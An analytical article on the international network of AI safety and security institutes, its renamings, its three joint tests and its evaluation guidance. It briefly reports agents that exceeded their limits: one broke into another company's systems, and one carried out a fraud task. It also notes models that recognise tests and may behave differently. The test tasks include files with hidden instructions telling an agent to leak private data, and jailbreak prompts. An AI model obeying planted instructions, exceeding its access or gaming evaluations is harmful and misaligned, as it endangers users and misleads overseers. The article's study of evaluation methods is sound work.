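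The American share was the largest, and it was to come through the foreign aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration began dismantling two months later. Members announced no common budget or secretariat, so each government pays for its own institute's part in the joint work.

### Dropping the word "safety"

Britain was the first to rename its institute, changing the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Axios (2025) quoted Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, as calling AI something "to supercharge, not suppress". Kyle wanted the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks to national security. Fortune (2025) reported that it stopped monitoring social harms such as misinformation and bias.

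The American institute was in more trouble. Its director left that month, and the US delegation to the AI summit in Paris did not include its technical staff, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). It also narrowly escaped major budget cuts. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a new name that kept the word "safety". Days later the Commerce Department instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration has since changed to CAISSI.

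The network followed in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to changing priorities and the need for measurement to keep up with AI. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, talked mainly about people needing to trust the technology before they adopt it. Two months later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gave a more political account, saying that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

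Not everyone accepted that the new names were a matter of focus. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described the network's renaming as the latest of several. Carvao (2025) had already argued that the American renaming marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The pattern continued in May 2026, when NIST's consortium of outside organisations became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with a brief that includes innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

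"Measurement" is a fair description of the members' joint work, and arguably a more accurate one than "safety", since their first joint test included school mathematics problems. But their stated aim has also changed, from understanding risks and ways of reducing them in 2024 to measuring and evaluating advanced AI capabilities now. An institute can measure precisely how well a model does chemistry without assessing whether the result is cause for concern.

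### Three institutes, one model

The network has published three joint tests, each more ambitious than the one before.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Safeguards against harmful requests | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Six anonymised models, two of them as judges |
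| Languages | 14, for general knowledge only | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Who ran the tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; Australia and Japan each repeated one language | Singapore for leaks and fraud, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first test. Its organisers wanted to find out what happens when separate institutes try to run the same test. They knew that the questions were too easy to reveal much about the model.

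All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step through GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. The American institute got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and Singapore's 89.9%. The teams then exchanged code and read one another's transcripts. They found that they had set different limits on how much the model could write and that their software extracted its final answer in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

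The British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points. The published uncertainties, 0.6 and 0.5, look like standard errors, because GSM8K's 1,319 problems would produce almost exactly those values. If they are, the agreement score that measurement laboratories use is 1.02, just above the limit of 1, beyond which chance is an unlikely explanation. So there may be a small difference in method that nobody has found.

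Reading comprehension produced a bigger gap, caused by different instructions rather than a bug. The institutes used SQuAD2.0, in which some questions can't be answered from the passage and the model should indicate this. The Singaporean and British institutes gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 77.5 and 73.3 respectively. The American institute told it to reason before answering and spent extra time improving the instructions, and it scored 82.7. The agreement score between the American and British results is nearly 10. Both measurements are correct, but the American one is closer to what the model can do when testers work on the instructions.

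Only the American institute ran the general knowledge questions. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, so part of the difference may come from the test. The teams concluded that institutes should agree on and register their methods before they start, and publish a range of scores under different instructions.

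### Safeguards in ten languages

For the second test, institutes translated thousands of prompts to see whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore's institute ran the whole test, and each participant judged the replies in the languages its staff knew.

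Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that one model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Most other languages lagged slightly behind English. Jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded to them acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, however, English did worse than several other languages.

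The exercise also tested how well an AI model can grade replies, a method institutes often use because human markers are slow and expensive. The AI judge disagreed with human markers on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15% of Telugu ones. Most often, the model being tested had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI judge passed the reply because of the warning. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained how to do it and recommended legal advice. The AI judge passed this reply, but the human marker did not.

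Some problems were visible only to people who knew the country. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It also found that a prompt about pirating T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense in Canada, where copyright in the poem expired in 2016. French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi replies tended to refuse indirectly because a blunt refusal would be rude, so a marker looking for the word "no" could miss a refusal. A single laboratory in London or Washington would probably have missed much of this, which is good evidence for spreading the work across countries.

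The published account is less useful to anyone repeating the test. It anonymises the results, so readers cannot tell which model did worse. It also describes both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, which fits Gemma but not Mistral Large, whose open version at the time had 123 billion. This mistake is careless because the first test had already shown how much the exact version matters.

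### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The third test moved from chatbots to agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the first, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information and used 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools that could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. In a third group, the user's request was vague enough that the agent might email the wrong person.

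The better agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the other 23%, far below the rates in the second test. The models and tasks were different, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. A low pass rate can also reflect incompetence as well as danger. On the vague tasks, an agent failed if it leaked a password, but also if it could not operate its tools, and in English roughly 30% of innocent tasks went wrong in execution. A more skilful agent might score as safer without being any more careful.

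AI judges did worse here too. They disagreed with human markers on about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually more lenient. Some agents also identified their environment as artificial. One completed an application with a false identity, then advised the user to run such simulations responsibly.

Britain led the hacking strand. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 puzzles, 40 of them at a professional level, in which an agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer. All three started with the same settings, and each then changed different ones to see which affected the results. One model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) in about 81% of its failed attempts at the professional-level puzzles. Doubling the limit hardly helped, because the model wasted most of its tokens.

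Faults in the test computers were a bigger worry. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the agents encountered them in 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made the models look less capable than they were. Its summary also contradicts the full report, in which Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random, while Model F was unaffected. The summary reverses the two models, so an institute that used it to choose settings would adjust the wrong one.

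### Where the Americans were

The United States helped to lead the first joint test but is not listed as a participant in the second or third. The full reports, the British summary and Australia's accounts all give the same list of participants. The only American contribution they record is in a footnote to the third report, which credits CAISI with the version of the professional-level hacking puzzles that the testers used.

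The United States had not left the network. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it among the countries at the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, where members released the third test. Kenya, which worked on both tests, is not on that list. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego that December and has written a paper with the British institute on how to analyse test records.

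Neither government has explained the gap publicly. The second test took place between November 2024 and February 2025, during the handover between American administrations, and the new administration left the institute's experts out of its Paris delegation. Politics is the obvious explanation, but the institute was small, had just lost its director and faced job cuts, so it might have dropped the work anyway. Either way, the country with most of the leading developers took no part in the two tests that dealt with safeguards, fraud and hacking.

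### What the members agree on

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should match the set-up to the question, which may be about a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should also check the quality of their results, report each test separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, state the uncertainty, and consider other languages and cultures.

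Few evaluators would object to any of this. The five questions on which members did not agree are more revealing:

- whether a test should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm
- what to do first when money and staff are short
- what information to share and what to withhold
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a complete AI system, and not just the model inside it

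The disagreement over risk models matters most. Two institutes can agree that a model completes 60% of some hacking tasks, but without a shared theory of how such scores relate to harm, they have no common basis for telling their ministers whether that is dangerous.

The first practical guidance followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is meant for third-party evaluators, the independent organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers existing tests that a computer can score, and its advice reflects the lessons of the joint tests. Evaluators should use the same marking rules for every model, check an AI judge against human markers, keep full records, and watch for models that cheat or behave differently because they recognise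 that they are being tested.

One of its rules deals with the kind of tuning that raised the American reading score in 2024. An evaluator who keeps improving the instructions may fit them to the particular questions, so the guidance suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final result. This works well with 10,000 questions, but a set of 40, like the professional-level hacking puzzles, leaves only 8 to 12. If a model solved five of ten, its score would be uncertain by about 31 percentage points either way. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, but most of the interesting tests are small because good tasks are expensive to write.

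The list of exclusions is long.

| Left out of the guidance | What it would help a government learn |
|---|---|
| Agents | What a system does when it can act and use tools over a long task |
| Safeguard testing | How easily a user can get round the developer's protections |
| Behavioural tendencies | How likely a model is to deceive, or to behave in some other way, when nobody asks it to |
| Human uplift studies | Whether a model helps people do something harder than they could with an Internet search |
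| Expert assessment | Whether a model can do specialised work to a professional standard |
| Open-world tests | How a system copes with messy tasks in realistic conditions |
| Building new tests | How to measure something for which no test exists |
| Interpretation | What a score means for a decision |

The network had reasons to start with automated tests. New evaluators will probably run these first, and the guidance refers readers to work by others on several of the subjects it leaves out. But in San Francisco the members made "interpreting tests of advanced AI systems" one of their jobs, and twenty months later their guidance explains how to produce test results but not how to use them.

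Individual members have tried to fill some of the gaps. Alongside the Canadian paper on disclosure, Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete systems in realistic conditions. According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute advised evaluators with little money to work out first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with a quick check. The French advice comes closest to the missing chapter on interpretation. The other members have not adopted these papers. The network plans to write about agents next, but it appears to have published nothing further by early December 2026.

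### Purpose, law and access

The network has settled on testing, one of the four jobs an assessment body can do, and specifically on testing methods. This purpose is clear, and a group of equal offices can manage it. However, the network's audience has shifted. The joint tests at least produced results that a government could look at, whereas the 2026 documents are mainly guidance for other organisations on how to test.

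The network is based on a statement of intent and a mission statement, not a treaty. Governments do not have to use its work or explain why they ignored it, whereas EU countries must do one or the other with joint health assessments. This lack of obligations made the network quick to set up, with six months between the Seoul summit and the first meeting. It also means that a member can skip two tests in a row without giving a reason.

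Members have no shared right to examine a model, so each depends on whatever access it can get at home. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models, according to *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* (2025), and later became the federal government's main point of contact for companies that want testing. Britain's institute also relies on companies' cooperation. Voluntary access is growing, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) starts from the premise that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. But a company that commits to giving one member's evaluator access has no obligation to give it to the other nine members.

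The EU's AI Office is the exception, because it now has legal powers that the other members of this voluntary network lack. It exercises them for the European Commission. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself, if necessary with access to its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the office was also one of the three members that ran the hacking tests.

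The Commission can't easily share that power with its partners. The act allows it to pass confidential information to foreign regulators only if they have an arrangement that protects the information, and most AI institutes are not regulators. The Commission could still help indirectly, because a developer that has had to prepare a model for European evaluators can give the British or Japanese institute the same access with little extra work.

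None of this has yet reached the joint tests, which relied mostly on open-weight models. Nothing suggests that the few closed models were unreleased. Open models make it easier to compare laboratories, but because the members used them, the tests did not show whether a developer would let ten governments' institutes examine the same unreleased model.

### Results, secrets and members

The network has made its best contribution on comparability, though mostly in its first two months. In the 2024 test, three institutes compared their scores, found an error of more than six points and explained it. The later exercises mainly divided up the work, with one institute running a test and others translating, marking or analysing. That is efficient, but outsiders learn little from it about whether Kenya's institute and France's would get the same answer independently. The network has no equivalent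 of the graded trials that chemical weapons laboratories must pass, and seven of its ten members took no part in the 2024 test, the only exercise that compared scores in this way.

Members have agreed on principles but never on a joint finding about a named model that a government might have to act on. Anonymous results avoid embarrassing developers and are reasonable in an exercise about method, but a minister who learned in 2025 that "Model B" had passed 23% of its safety tasks could not find out whether hospitals in their own country were using it.

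The network has been able to postpone decisions about secrecy because its tests used public models and mostly public questions. It has no published rules on who may see a sensitive result, and in February it had still not decided what to share. Thurnherr's tiers and the Canadian paper offer two possible answers, but the members have chosen neither.

The network has few members, but they are well suited to testing: they include the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, and several countries with experienced laboratories. China is the most obvious absentee. India is not a member either, though it hosted one of the network's meetings during its AI summit in February 2026. Kenya, the only African member, has had more than a token role, contributing a set of fraud tasks as well as translations.

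The network has survived political change better than many people expected in early 2025. The American administration distrusted international AI governance, renamed its institute and cut back its part in joint tests, but it stayed a member and hosted a meeting. Britain took over the coordination. To survive, the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and may also have narrowed its subject, because the guidance published since the renaming leaves out the safeguards and agents that the 2025 tests covered.

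American influence also remains strong, which could become a weakness. The network's guidance builds on a NIST draft, and NIST said the February principles reflected much of CAISI's work. Now that the American institute has stopped publishing research and has no permanent leader, the other institutes may have to maintain methods that it largely designed.

### A sound slow start or too weak?

Supporters can point out that the network found real mistakes at very little cost. Singapore's first mathematics score would have misled anyone who relied on it, and three teams found the cause within weeks by reading one another's code. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban also started with easy exchanges and left political conclusions to others. The network's modest aims may also have kept it together. If it had claimed the right to declare an American model unsafe, the United States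 would probably have left in 2025, and the others would have lost their link to the country where most frontier developers work.

Critics can make a strong objection that AI is changing while the institutes learn to measure it, whereas earthquakes did not change while seismologists learned to measure them. The network took twenty months from its first meeting to issue its first guidance. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as estimated in a study cited by the UN's scientific panel, it grew between 7 and 32 times in that period. The guidance covered models that answer questions, and it appeared in the same summer that agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

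The first argument explains 2024 and early 2025 well, since three joint tests in eight months, each harder than the last, is roughly how a new network should grow. It explains the period since July 2025 much less well. No fourth test appears to have followed in more than sixteen months, although models improved greatly and the third test had shown that agents needed the most work. The seismologists' trials were years apart, but each was larger than the one before, and the seismologists never substituted written guidance on running trials for a trial itself.

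The network still has some use because the staff, software and habits that produced the earlier tests remain. It also has a new reason to use them, since the governments and companies that signed the Paris declaration in November expect it to help make evaluations of frontier models comparable. Nine of the signatories are developers whose models it would need, but the declaration does not require any of them to provide a model before release.
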